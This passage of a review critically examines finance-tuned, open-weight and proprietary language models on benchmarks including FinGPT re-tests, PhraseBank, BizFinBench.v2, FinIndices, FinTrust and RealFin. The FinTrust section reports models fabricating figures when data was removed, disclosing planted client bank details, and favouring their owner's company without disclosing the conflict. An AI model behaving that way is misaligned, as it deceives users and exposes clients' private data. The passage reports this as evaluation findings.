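| Financial PhraseBank | 78 | 86 | 86 |
| FinQA | 62.9 | 68.8 | 69 |
| Entity recognition | 83.2 | 56.7 | 83 |

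The re-test therefore combines scores from both versions, perhaps because the survey does the same. On entity recognition, FinGPT's 69.8 is 13 points below GPT-4's first score and 13 points above its second, so the ranking depends on which score is used. Determining which comparison is fairer would require running both models on the same sentences with comparable prompts.

Results from the first version have also been reused in other work. FinMA's developers took some of their GPT-4 scores from an earlier paper, and their figures of 0.78 on PhraseBank, 63% on FinQA and 0.76 on ConvFinQA all match it. Papers that appear to agree about GPT-4 may therefore be repeating the same measurement from spring 2023.

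The scores on headlines come from different sets of questions. The original dataset has 11,412 headlines and asks nine yes/no questions about each, such as whether the headline mentions a rising gold price. FinGPT's version has nine rows per headline, or about 102,700 in total. Li and colleagues could obtain only a filtered version with six questions per headline. They showed GPT-4 five solved examples, while FinGPT's adapter had trained on about 82,000 rows.

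In the published prompt for this task, Djagba and Odinakachukwu ask FinGPT to classify the sentiment of a headline but do not specify which of the nine questions to answer. A model could hardly reach 95.5% without that information, so the prompt they actually used must have included the question. Anyone using the published prompt would therefore be running a different test.

### What the adapters had trained on

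The multi-task adapter had already been trained on several of these tasks. Neng Wang, Hongyang Yang and Christina Dan Wang (2023), in *FinGPT: Instruction Tuning Benchmark for Open-Source Large Language Models in Financial Datasets*, list its training data: PhraseBank, FiQA-SA and two other sentiment datasets, the gold headlines, the loan-agreement entities and a set of relations between companies and people. The list does not include FinQA, ConvFinQA or earnings-call summaries. FinGPT's model card for the adapter demonstrates four tasks, none of which is answering questions that require a calculation.

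With few exceptions, therefore, FinGPT did well on the datasets it had trained on and badly on the others. The re-test doesn't show whether FinGPT fails at calculation because calculation is hard or because the adapter wasn't trained to do it.

FinMA helps to separate the two explanations. Xie and colleagues did train it on FinQA and ConvFinQA, yet it scored only 4% and 20% on them in the re-test. Training on these datasets was not enough, which fits their view that the LLaMA base model was poor at mathematics. But FinQANet, a system built for these questions on a much smaller language model, did far better. In the first version of Li and colleagues' study, it scored 61.2% on FinQA and 68.9% on ConvFinQA, against 62.9% and 76.5% for GPT-4. So FinGPT's failure is not evidence that tuning for finance can't produce a model that is good at financial calculations.

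Keeping training and test rows separate would at least rule out memorised answers. The re-test's PhraseBank score of 87.6 is close to the 0.882 that FinGPT's developers reported, so there is no sign of a problem there. However, FinGPT's lead over GPT-4 is weak evidence that it performs better, because the margin of error on 970 sentences is about 2 points.

On FiQA-SA, FinGPT unexpectedly scored higher in the outside test than its developers had reported. It got 225 of 235 texts right, or 95.7%, compared with the reported 0.874. One possible cause is that the two teams divided the dataset differently. AI4Finance Foundation publishes a sentiment training set of 76,800 rows with no matching test set, while the re-test took its 235 texts from the suite that FinMA's developers assembled, so some of those texts could have been in FinGPT's training rows. The teams may also have converted FiQA-SA's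 numerical scores into positive, neutral and negative labels differently. Both sets of rows are public, so anyone could check for duplicates.

### How many FinQA questions did FinGPT answer?

For the calculation tasks, Djagba and Odinakachukwu took the first 50 test questions from FinQA and the first 200 from ConvFinQA. They scored only questions where both the reference answer and FinGPT's output contained a valid number. The paper does not report how many questions remained, though the percentages give some indication of the number.

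FinGPT's score of 3.8% can't be based on all 50 questions, because that would mean 1.9 correct answers. With 50 or fewer questions, the only result that rounds to 3.8% is one correct answer out of 26. If FinGPT was scored on 26 questions, nearly half of the original 50 were left out, and it got only one right.

The simple formula for the margin of error does not work with so few correct answers, because the lower end of the interval would be negative. A common replacement is the Wilson interval, where p is the score, n the number of questions and z is 1.96:

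(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 1/26 and n = 26, the interval runs from about 0.7% to 19%. Even 19% is far below GPT-4's 69%, and below the 51% that Li and colleagues list for people without financial expertise. The ranking therefore holds, but 3.8% is too uncertain to support finer comparisons, such as with FinMA's 4%.

FinGPT's ConvFinQA score of 28.47% does not correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 200 either. With ordinary rounding, it fits 41 out of 144 or 39 out of 137, which would mean that about 60 questions were left out. A bank that needs an answer would count a reply with no number as wrong. If the omitted questions were scored that way, FinGPT would get about 20% and lose its 8-point lead over FinMA.

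Another scoring rule favoured FinGPT. When its FinQA output contained several numbers, Djagba and Odinakachukwu scored the one nearest to the correct answer. Suppose the answer is 138 and FinGPT writes "120, 138, 18". FinGPT gets the point for 138, although a user who didn't already know the answer would have no reason to choose that number.

Other settings put FinGPT at a disadvantage. The test limited the model's answers to 34 tokens, too few to write out most calculations, and Li and colleagues found that asking models to reason in steps raised accuracy by 20 to 30%. It also cut off FinQA inputs at 768 tokens and ConvFinQA inputs at 1,012, so a long passage with a table could lose a figure needed to answer the question. The re-test reports GPT-4's scores as exact matches, while Li and colleagues report them as accuracy. If their grading tolerated rounding and the re-test's didn't, some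 of the gap comes from the scoring.

Some of these choices raise the score and others lower it, and nobody can calculate their net effect from the published results. They can't easily explain a 65-point gap on FinQA, though. FinGPT's multi-task adapter did badly on these questions, but a fair estimate of how badly would require testing both models on all the questions, with the full passages and the same scoring rule.

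### Tuning a setting on the test sentences

The entity score has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how much the model is allowed to write. FinGPT scored 38% when the re-test let it write up to 64 tokens per sentence, and about 69% after Djagba and Odinakachukwu reduced the limit to 34. They explain that the shorter limit reduced hallucination, since the model had less room to list entities that were not in the sentence.

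They describe only one set of 98 sentences for both choosing the limit and reporting the score, and a limit that suits those sentences may not suit others. It would have been sounder to choose the limit on some of the 511 training sentences and then run the test once. The adjustment also gave FinGPT help that GPT-4 did not get, although Li and colleagues helped GPT-4 in another way, by showing it twenty solved examples in the first version of their study.

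A 34-token limit can cut off answers about long sentences. FinGPT's model card shows the adapter listing eight entities from one sentence of a loan agreement, and the limit would stop that answer about halfway. The change from 38% to 69% is more informative than either score because it shows how much one output setting can change a result with the same model.

### FinGPT-Forecaster

FinGPT-Forecaster correctly predicted the direction of share prices 47.0% of the time on the CIKM18 dataset, 48.5% on StockNet and 52.8% on BigData22. Random guesses would average about 50% if rises and falls were equally common. GPT-4 did not do much better, at 52 to 57%. Lee and colleagues put the best specialised systems at 58%.

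Forecaster's developers designed it to read several weeks of company news, with financial data if the user wants them, and predict the following week's price movement. Its training data covered the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. The re-test instead used three datasets that Lee and colleagues describe as collections of tweets and past prices, with the next day's movement as the target. The datasets leave out small movements, so that in StockNet, for example, only a gain of more than 0.55% counts as a rise and only a loss of more than 0.5% as a fall. The re-test is therefore evidence that Forecaster does not transfer to daily predictions from tweets, but it does not establish how well the tool makes the weekly predictions it was built for.

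Even Forecaster's low scores may overstate its ability. The datasets cover periods between 2014 and 2020, and Llama 2 came out in 2023, so its training text could have included accounts of what happened to these shares. That look-ahead bias should have raised the scores, but Forecaster still did no better than guessing.

It is also unclear which data produced the CIKM18 result. Djagba and Odinakachukwu link that name to the earnings-call summaries in one place and to the data they also call StockNet in another. They write that Forecaster beat traditional baselines "in some configurations", but their results table has no baseline for any of the three datasets. They also report that the model leans towards predicting rises and that simulated purchases on its advice did better than simulated short sales, which one would expect from almost any model in a rising market.

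### Why the summaries failed

FinGPT could not summarise earnings calls. Djagba and Odinakachukwu describe its output as generic or fragmentary text unrelated to the call, and they gave it no score. They blame the "decoder-only" architecture of Llama 2, which processes each word using only the words before it. They say such a model can't condense a document because it has no access to the whole text. An encoder-decoder model instead processes the entire document in both directions before it writes.

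But a summary comes after the document. When a decoder-only model writes the first word of the summary, every word of the document is already behind it and available. If x is the document and y₁, y₂, … are the words of the summary, the model computes

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

This is the same probability, P(y | x), that Djagba and Odinakachukwu describe as the special advantage of encoder-decoder models. A decoder-only model does differ in that it cannot use a later sentence to update its representation of an earlier one. That might make a summary somewhat worse, but it would not make the summary unrelated to its source.

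The re-test's own table also counts against the explanation. GPT-4 scores 30 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and FinMA scores 8. Lee and colleagues describe the GPT family as decoder-only, and FinMA's base model is too. If the two models share a basic architecture, something else is causing most of the difference between their scores. Specialised systems reach 47, so a better design may still help.

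Training and input length are more likely causes. The multi-task adapter was never trained to summarise, and its training texts were at most 512 tokens long. The transcript of an hour-long call runs to thousands of words, and Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens at a time. The simplest test of these explanations would be to give the same shortened transcripts to Llama 2 with and without the adapter. If the base model wrote passable summaries and the adapted one didn't, the adapter would be the cause.

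### Financial PhraseBank and its easy half

Financial PhraseBank appears in nearly every study of financial sentiment, including the re-test. People with a background in finance or business labelled its 4,845 sentences, and because they often disagreed, researchers can choose how much agreement to require. The full set includes every sentence on which at least half of the annotators agreed, while a smaller set includes only the 2,264 sentences on which all of them agreed.

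Whether a model is tested on the full set of sentences or only on those the annotators labeled unanimously can matter more than the choice of model. In the first version of Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.78 on the full set to 0.90 on the unanimous one, and the score of FinBERT, a small finance-tuned model, rose from 0.84 to 0.95. A score in the nineties on the unanimous set therefore does not show that a model is better than FinGPT, which scored 87.6 on the full set. The unanimous set also leaves out the sentences that divided human experts, which are the ones a careful user would most like help with.

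PhraseBank is also training data for FinGPT, FinMA and many smaller models. Xie and colleagues list it among the texts used to train FinBERT. A newer study shows how training on it affects the results.

### Small open-weight models beside Claude

*Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (Bisharat and Hean, 2026) compares twelve ways of measuring sentiment, then adds Claude Opus 4.5, a proprietary model from Anthropic. Three of the twelve count positive and negative words from a list, five are small finance-tuned models, and four are general open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Bisharat and Hean ran them all on the 2,264 unanimous sentences and gave Claude the same prompt as the open-weight models, so this is a direct comparison, unlike the FinGPT re-test. They report no outside funding and no competing interests.

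| Model | Kind | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | Word list | 54.3 |
| VADER | Word list | 57.1 |
| Loughran–McDonald | Financial word list | 64.3 |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | General, open-weight | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | General, open-weight | 82.3 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | General, open-weight | 88.7 |
| FinBERT-Tone | Finance-tuned | 91.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | General, open-weight | 92.1 |
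| Claude Opus 4.5 | General, proprietary | 93.6 |
| FinBERT | Finance-tuned | 97.2 |
| FinancialBERT | Finance-tuned | 98.9 |
| DistilRoBERTa-Financial | Finance-tuned | 99.7 |
| RoBERTa-Large-Financial | Finance-tuned | 99.9 |

About 61% of the sentences are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would beat two of the three word lists.

The top scores in the table are misleading. Developers fine-tuned both RoBERTa models on PhraseBank, and Bisharat and Hean warn that this partly explains their near-perfect scores. The same problem affects FinBERT and may affect FinancialBERT, which scored 98.9%. Bisharat and Hean treat FinBERT-Tone as the fairer representative of finance-tuned models because it was not trained on PhraseBank. Qwen 2.5 matched it without any financial tuning, though PhraseBank may also have been in the general models' training data.

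Bisharat and Hean also report that Qwen and Claude are statistically tied. They used McNemar's test, which uses only the sentences that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the two models were equally good, each should be right on about half of these.

This tie looks surprising given the published figures. Qwen made about 179 mistakes and Claude about 145. For that gap of 34 to count as a tie, the models must have disagreed on at least about 280 sentences, which is possible only if they shared about 20 mistakes or fewer. Rounding in the published percentages could raise that limit to about three dozen. Language models tend to get the same difficult sentences wrong, so one would expect more shared mistakes. This is an inference from rounded totals, and the models' individual answers would show how many mistakes they actually shared.

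Either way, the difference is small in practice. Claude labels about 15 more sentences per thousand correctly, and a 3-billion-parameter model can run on an ordinary laptop. The study supports the claim that a small open-weight model is good enough for sorting clear, short sentences. But the choice of model matters, because Gemma scored 19 points lower than Qwen, and Mistral also did worse than Qwen despite having more than twice as many parameters. The study does not support Bisharat and Hean's conclusion that leading proprietary models offer little extra benefit for financial sentiment analysis in general, because it tested only one such model and its benchmark left out every sentence on which experts disagreed.

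### Linguistic and economic validity

A model may agree with expert readers without measuring anything that matters to investors. Bisharat and Hean call agreement with human labels "linguistic validity". They use "economic validity" to mean that a model's sentiment scores are related to real outcomes, such as a company's profits or share price.

To test the second kind, the researchers collected 221 quarterly earnings press releases from 15 large American companies, published between 2022 and the middle of 2026. Each model scored every release. The researchers compared the scores with the earnings surprise (the percentage by which earnings per share beat or missed analysts' forecasts) and with the change in the share price from the close on the announcement day to the close on the next trading day. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the releases on two measures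 and so limits the influence of extreme values. This was sensible because the surprises ranged from about −1,534% to 3,121%.

No model's sentiment, including Claude's, had a statistically significant association with next-day returns. Several finance-tuned models did have a significant positive association with earnings surprises, and FinancialBERT's was the strongest. Among the open-weight models, Bisharat and Hean single out Mistral and Llama 3.2 for positive but less precise correlations. They do not mention Qwen there, although it had agreed best with the human labels. All the models did better when a company had beaten or missed its forecast by a wide margin.

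The result for earnings surprises is easier to interpret. A company usually writes a cheerful press release after a very good quarter, and the models' scores reflect that. But because companies write these releases about themselves, the tone tends to be positive anyway. The four open-weight models gave the releases average scores between 0.64 and 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1, which leaves little variation for telling one ordinary quarter from another.

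The lack of a link with share prices is weaker evidence against one than it appears. With 221 releases, a correlation must exceed about 0.13 to be statistically significant. A study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.19 about one time in five, and would usually miss one of 0.05. Each company also contributed about 15 releases, often in much the same style, but the confidence intervals are calculated as if the releases were unrelated. Bisharat and Hean chose companies that analysts and journalists follow closely, whose share prices probably absorb news within minutes. They acknowledge that the result might differ for smaller companies.

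The timing of the returns may matter even more. Nearly half the companies in the sample, including JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and Coca-Cola, usually publish their results before the stock market opens. Their shares react that day, but the study measures returns from the close, after most of the reaction is over. The measure does capture the reaction for companies like Apple and Microsoft, which publish after the close. A better test would start from the last closing price before each release and subtract the overall market's movement.

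## Benchmarks that test finance-tuned, general open-weight and proprietary models together

Djagba and Odinakachukwu compared their own FinGPT scores with GPT-4 scores from other papers. A shared benchmark avoids the resulting mismatches because one team gives every model the same questions and prompts and grades the answers by the same rule. Readers can then compare the scores directly.

Models in the same benchmark may differ in ways that have nothing to do with finance. Most downloadable finance-tuned models have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, while the largest general open-weight models have several hundred billion. Finance-tuned models are also often built on a base model a generation older than the general models they are compared with. If a finance-tuned model scores lower, the cause may be its size, its older base or the tuning. To tell these apart, a tester has to include the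 base model, and preferably a recent general model of similar size.

Two finance-tuned models, Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1, appear in most recent comparisons. Shanghai University of Finance and Economics built Fin-R1, which has 7 billion parameters, on Alibaba's general open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DianJin-R1 comes from Alibaba itself, in a 7-billion version on the same base and a 32-billion version on a larger Qwen2.5 model. Both learned to reason in steps before answering, partly through a kind of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one training question, and each answer i earns a reward rᵢ, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

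Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer has one of about −0.6. The method improves whatever earns rewards on the training questions, so only a test on other tasks can show whether the skill carries over.

### BizFinBench.v2

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the largest of these comparisons, *BizFinBench.v2*, from user queries on a commercial platform for investors. They sorted the queries into tasks and removed personal data. Ten staff members with at least five years' experience then screened the questions, and six senior experts checked them again. The 28,860 questions cover Chinese and American shares. In one task, the model has to identify which of many news items made a share price jump. Other tasks include calculating indicators,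 putting events in causal order and ranking companies from their full financial reports.

The benchmark grades accuracy against known answers. For two tasks, the model gives a range that must contain the true value. The permitted error is 10% for a user's sentiment score and 1% for a share's closing price. The overall score is the unweighted average of nine tasks, so the 604 questions about hypothetical events count as much as the 4,497 about long conversations.

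Guo and colleagues tested each model twice, once asking only for the final answer and once asking it to write out its reasoning first.

| Model | Kind | Answer only (%) | Written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 61.5 | 54.6 |
| Gemini-3 | Proprietary | 61.3 | 56.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | Proprietary | 59.4 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | General, open-weight | 53.3 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General, open-weight | 41.5 | 50.4 |
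| Qwen3-32B | General, open-weight | 41.3 | 36.4 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | Proprietary | 39.5 | 13.7 |
| Grok-4 | Proprietary | 37.2 | 37.7 |
| DianJin-R1 (32 billion) | Finance-tuned | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| FinX1 (70 billion) | Finance-tuned | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| Fino1 (14 billion) | Finance-tuned | 21.8 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General, open-weight | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Fin-R1 (7 billion) | Finance-tuned | 11.5 | 14.2 |

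The best proprietary model led the best open-weight one by 8.2 points when models gave only an answer, and by 4.2 points when they wrote out their reasoning. One task, ranking companies from their reports, accounts for 3.5 of the 8.2 points. GPT-5 scored 54.1% on it and Qwen3-235B scored 22.5%, below a general model with 7 billion parameters. Qwen3-235B did well on most other tasks, so its low score on this one may come from the length of the input or the form of the answer. It also had the best score of any model at predicting closing prices, 36.9%, compared with 32.3% for two financial experts.

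Some of the lower scores seem unreliable as measures of ability. DeepSeek-R1 answered 8.1% of the hypothetical questions correctly in one setting and 55.9% in the other. Gemini-3's score on closing prices fell from 34.9% to 0.9% when it wrote out its reasoning. Guo and colleagues attribute such changes to strengths and weaknesses in reasoning, but the prompt may also have affected whether the grading program could read the answer. The results for Claude-Sonnet-4 and Grok-4 therefore don't show that open-weight models have overtaken them.

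The finance-tuned models did badly in both settings. Guo and colleagues attribute this to training data taken from public datasets and too narrow a range of tasks, but they did not test that explanation. They compare DianJin-R1 with Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size that scored 5.6 points higher, but Qwen3-32B belongs to a newer generation than DianJin-R1's base. Fin-R1 allows a cleaner comparison because the table includes its base model, which scored 9.5 points higher. Part of that gap comes from Fin-R1's score of 0.5% on checking financial data. With written reasoning, Fin-R1 scored 35.7% on that task, ahead of its base, but it was still 5.4 points behind overall.

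Guo and colleagues describe 84.8%, the two experts' average score, as the standard for practical use. The experts scored only 57.9% when judging users' sentiment.

The builders have a stake in the subject. HiThink Research, which led the project, belongs to the investment-information company Tonghuashun, and its partner, Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, developed Fin-R1. A poor score on the developer's own test is credible, as with Ant's model on FinFIRST. Outsiders can't fully check how the team selected questions, because the reviewers' rules are confidential.

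A separate task gave six general models, and no finance-tuned ones, $10,000 each in simulated money to invest at real market prices from November 2025 to March 2026. DeepSeek-R1 gained 47%, after falling as much as 53% from its peak, and the other five lost between 2% and 14%. Dividing the money equally among the shares gained 22% to 33%, depending on how often the portfolio was rebalanced. One account per model over a single market period is too little evidence to rank the models.

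### Separating the tuning from the base

A benchmark on finding mistakes in financial documents makes it possible to measure the effects of tuning and of a newer base model separately. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 973 documents, mostly Chinese. They chose documents published after February 2025 to reduce the risk that the models had seen them in training, and used GPT-4o to insert 4,123 errors of 15 types. Some errors can be spotted with general knowledge alone, such as the date 31 April. Others involve financial terms, such as calling a price-to-earnings ratio a price-to-book ratio. Spotting the hardest ones requires comparing distant passages, as when a report gives growth as 10.9% in the text and 5.7% in a table.

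The benchmark reports F1, and a model gets credit only if it quotes the faulty sentence and names the right type of error.

| Model | What it is | Overall F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with financial tuning | 3.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Base of Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1-7B | 9.85 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with financial tuning | 15.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Newer general model | 17.44 |
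| Qwen3-8B | Newer general model | 39.99 |
| Qwen3-14B | Newer, larger general model | 43.15 |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 48.34 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned on planted errors | Newer general model with tuning for this task | 53.85 |
| Human readers | | 63.63 |

Someone who looked only at DianJin-R1-7B and Qwen3-8B might conclude that financial tuning had made a model worse. The score of DianJin-R1-7B's own base shows otherwise. The difference between the two models splits into two parts:

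tuned − newer = (tuned − own base) + (own base − newer)

15.81 − 39.99 = (15.81 − 9.85) + (9.85 − 39.99)

−24.18 = 5.96 − 30.14

Tuning raised the model's score by about 6 points, but its older base had put it 30 points behind Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B is therefore the better choice for a bank choosing between the two, though the 6-point gain is the relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to tune a model.

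The 30-point gap reflects more than the models' ages. Users can switch off Qwen3-8B's step-by-step reasoning, and without it the model scores 17.44. About 7.6 of the 30 points therefore come from using a newer, slightly larger model, and 22.6 come from letting it reason. DianJin-R1-7B also reasons, so a missing reasoning mode does not explain its low score. Alibaba's method for making Qwen3 reason worked much better on this task than DianJin-R1-7B's financial reasoning training did.

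The effect of tuning also varies. Fin-R1 started from the same base as DianJin-R1-7B and lost 6.7 points. Further training can also make a newer model worse. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored 23.31, well below the original.

He and colleagues conclude that the base model largely sets the upper limit on what tuning can achieve. Their results are consistent with that view but don't establish it, because nobody applied DianJin-R1's training to Qwen3-8B. That experiment would show whether the 6-point gain persists with a stronger base model or disappears because that model already has the skills the training adds.

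Their tuning experiment is more encouraging. Training Qwen3-14B on other planted errors raised its score by 10.7 points, to above GPT-4o's. Its scores on five other kinds of financial exercise changed by at most about 2 points. However, the same method produced the training and test errors, so the tuned model had been trained on the kinds of mistakes that GPT-4o tends to write. GPT-4o also screened the planted errors before five experts reviewed them, which gave it an advantage because it may have discarded some that it couldn't recognise.

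Errors made by companies would be a better check than errors invented by a language model. *FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,102 test items built from mistakes in American company filings that an industry body, the XBRL US Data Quality Committee, had flagged using fixed rules. These mistakes concern the labels and arithmetic of the filings' machine-readable data, so they differ from a slip in a contract or a research report.

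Document length was a serious obstacle for every model He and colleagues tested. The best score by any model was about 60% on industry research reports, which are short, and under 10% on bond prospectuses. Financial Touchstone, a separate comparison, tests long documents directly, using company annual reports.

### Deriving indicators with and without formulas

Company accounts rarely include every figure an analyst wants. Suppose a company's revenue was 60 million in the first half of 2025, 110 million in all of 2024 and 50 million in the first half of 2024. Its revenue over the latest twelve months is 60 + 110 − 50, or 120 million. To calculate this, a model has to find three figures in three reports and combine them correctly.

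The FinIndices benchmark tests this skill. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on statements from 829 listed companies and 384 financial indicators. The average input is about 16,000 tokens long. Some questions include reports for irrelevant periods, and others leave out a necessary report, so the correct response is to say that the information is insufficient. Of the 640 test questions, 483 require one number and 157 require a table. Three experts checked each answer.

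Every model attempted the questions once with the formula supplied and once without.

| Model | Kind | One number, formula (%) | One number, no formula (%) | Table, formula (%) | Table, no formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Proprietary | 79.6 | 64.9 | 70.7 | 38.2 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | Proprietary | 78.5 | 65.8 | 65.6 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Listed as open-weight | 78.5 | 58.2 | 72.8 | 34.0 |
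| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General, open-weight | 69.2 | 52.7 | 48.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | General, open-weight | 62.4 | 48.2 | 26.5 | 12.5 |
| DianJin-R1-32B | Finance-tuned | 41.3 | 32.4 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Fin-o1-14B | Finance-tuned | 28.2 | 18.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| FinX1 | Finance-tuned | 12.5 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Fin-R1 | Finance-tuned | 10.9 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without formulas, DianJin-R1-32B scored far below general models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has a similar total number of parameters. This is surprising because finance tuning supposedly adds accounting knowledge, which might be expected to help most when no formula is given. However, the table can't show whether tuning helped DianJin-R1-32B, because Tong and colleagues did not test the Qwen2.5 model it is based on.

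The very low table scores partly reflect strict grading. Tables have 7.75 values on average, and one wrong value fails the whole table. If errors were independent, a model that got 95.6% of values right would complete about 71% of tables, and one that got 88% right would complete about 38%. Those rates match Gemini-3.1-Pro's scores with and without formulas. This is only a rough guide because errors tend to cluster. For example, one misunderstood formula can make a whole row wrong. The grading is lenient in one respect, because it checks that each required number appears in the table but not that it is in the right cell.

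The gap between open-weight and proprietary models depends on whether Qwen3.7-Max counts as open-weight. Tong and colleagues list it as such, but the earlier Qwen3-Max was proprietary. If it counts, the two kinds of model perform about equally when they have the formula. Its 2-point lead over Gemini-3.1-Pro on tables is well within the margin of error, which is about 7 points for 157 questions. If it doesn't count, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a safer representative of open-weight models, and it trails by 10 points on single numbers and 22 on tables. Most of the paper's authors work for Alibaba, many on the team that makes the Qwen models, so they also have a stake in this comparison.

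The benchmark's much larger training set is less reliable. Gemini-3.1-Pro completed 70.7% of the tables in the test set but 34.5% in a sample from the training set, and the other leading models showed similar drops. Wrong reference answers are a likely cause, since a program calculated them and experts reviewed only the test set.

Tong and colleagues also tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 6,301 worked solutions written by Gemini. Without formulas, its score on single numbers rose from 47.9% to 56.5%, above DeepSeek-V4-Pro and close to Qwen3.7-Max. Its score on tables rose from 15.3% to 19.1%, or six more tables out of 157. The untuned model scored 12.5% on these tables in the main comparison, so part of the improvement could be ordinary variation between runs.

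### Conduct under FinTrust

A model that calculates well can still invent a figure or reveal a client's account number. *FINTRUST* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests for such failures with 15,680 questions covering seven aspects of trustworthiness. The researchers tested four proprietary models, four general open-weight models and three finance-tuned ones: Fin-R1, DianJin-R1-7B and the 70-billion-parameter FinX1. They work at universities and had no model of their own in the test, but they used GPT-4.1 mini, one of the tested models, to grade many of the answers.

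| What the test measures | Proprietary | General open-weight | Finance-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a number when the data had been removed (%, lower is better) | 19 to 37 | 18 to 39 | 25 to 31 |
| Correct calculations (%) | 61 to 64 | 48 to 59 | 32 to 58 |
| Difference in treatment of industries (Cohen's d, lower is better) | 0.27 to 1.18 | 0.17 to 1.18 | 0.22 to 0.94 |
| Handling of unanswerable questions (1 to 6) | 3.9 to 4.3 | 3.1 to 4.5 | Not tested |
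| Disclosed a conflict of interest (%) | 0.6 to 7.2 | 1.5 to 4.7 | 0.5 to 14.1 |
| Conclusions drawn from two companies' reports (1 to 5) | 4.4 to 4.5 | 4.3 to 4.4 | 3.6 to 4.5 |

Hu and colleagues tested truthfulness by removing the relevant numbers from financial documents and recording how often a model answered anyway. The hallucination rates, defined this way, overlap almost completely across the three groups and depend more on the model than on its group. The finance-tuned models' rates are also imprecise. The test has 1,000 questions, but the published percentages are consistent with only 79 answers for DianJin-R1 and 77 for FinX1, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points.

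Proprietary models had a clearer lead in calculation. Size explains some of the spread among the finance-tuned models, since the larger FinX1 scored 58% while the two 7-billion-parameter models scored 32% and 39%. FinX1 and DianJin-R1 did slightly better than all four general open-weight models at drawing conclusions from two companies' reports.

In one of the two fairness tests, models are asked whether to buy or sell companies, without further information, to measure whether they favour some industries. The score is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest bias at 0.17, followed by DianJin-R1 and Fin-R1. But the scores fall into two separate groups, from 0.17 to 0.35 and from 0.94 to 1.18. Hu and colleagues used the probabilities of "buy" and "sell" for models where these were available and counted "buy" answers for the others. The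 gap between the groups may therefore come from the method rather than the models.

The other part gives a model a loan applicant's details, then changes the age, sex or race to see whether the decision changes. Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 did best here, combining correct decisions with consistency across these changes. This is the strongest result for finance-tuned models in FinTrust.

The finance-tuned models did worst on privacy. Hu and colleagues put invented bank details and identity numbers in the model's input and then asked for them. OpenAI's o4-mini refused most often, while all three finance-tuned models almost never refused. Hu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning damaged the models' ability to protect such information, but they did not test the base models, which may have had the same weakness. Either way, a bank would have to control access to client data outside the model.

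The remaining tests cover robustness, safety and transparency. Models were good at questions with spelling mistakes or scanning errors but worse at recognising questions they couldn't answer. Hu and colleagues left the finance-tuned models out of that test because the documents were often too long for them. In the safety test, o4-mini refused requests for help with financial crime most consistently. In the transparency test, a model had to recommend one of two companies for investment after being told that its owner also owned one of them. Most models shifted towards the owner's company, and none regularly disclosed the connection. DianJin-R1 mentioned it most often, in 14.1% of its written reasoning.

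### Noticing what a question leaves out

*RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at unanswerable questions. It starts with 1,178 questions in English and Chinese, written in the style of professional finance and accounting exams. Two annotators then wrote 842 revised questions, each lacking a condition needed to reach a single answer. A careful professional would ask for the missing condition, such as the applicable accounting standard or valuation method.

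The headline scores don't measure that response, because Dai and colleagues count an answer to a revised question as correct if it matches the reference answer, even though the remaining information no longer supports it. In one example, an auditor discovers fraud, but the question doesn't name the auditing standard. GPT-5.1-mini assumed a standard without saying so, gave the reference answer and was marked correct.

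Finance-tuned models had about a fifth of the best results across topics and question types on the revised questions. Under this scoring rule, that mostly shows how often their guesses matched the reference answer. Fin-R1's score on the Chinese questions rose from 7.6% to 73.1% when information was missing. Removing information can't have improved its reasoning, so the revised questions may be easier to guess. In the example that Dai and colleagues print, the complete Chinese question has three correct options, while the revised version has one.

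They also replaced the reference answer with "none of the above" and, for eight open models, checked whether the explanation mentioned the missing condition. This check is a much better measure of whether a model detected that the condition was missing.

| Model | Kind | Complete English questions correct (%) | Named the missing condition, English (%) | Named the missing condition, Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
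| Fin-R1 | Finance-tuned | 54.1 | 42.5 | 41.1 |
| DianJin-R1-32B | Finance-tuned | 73.0 | 29.2 | 5.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General, open-weight | 78.4 | 20.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | General, open-weight | 69.7 | 12.3 | 4.0 |
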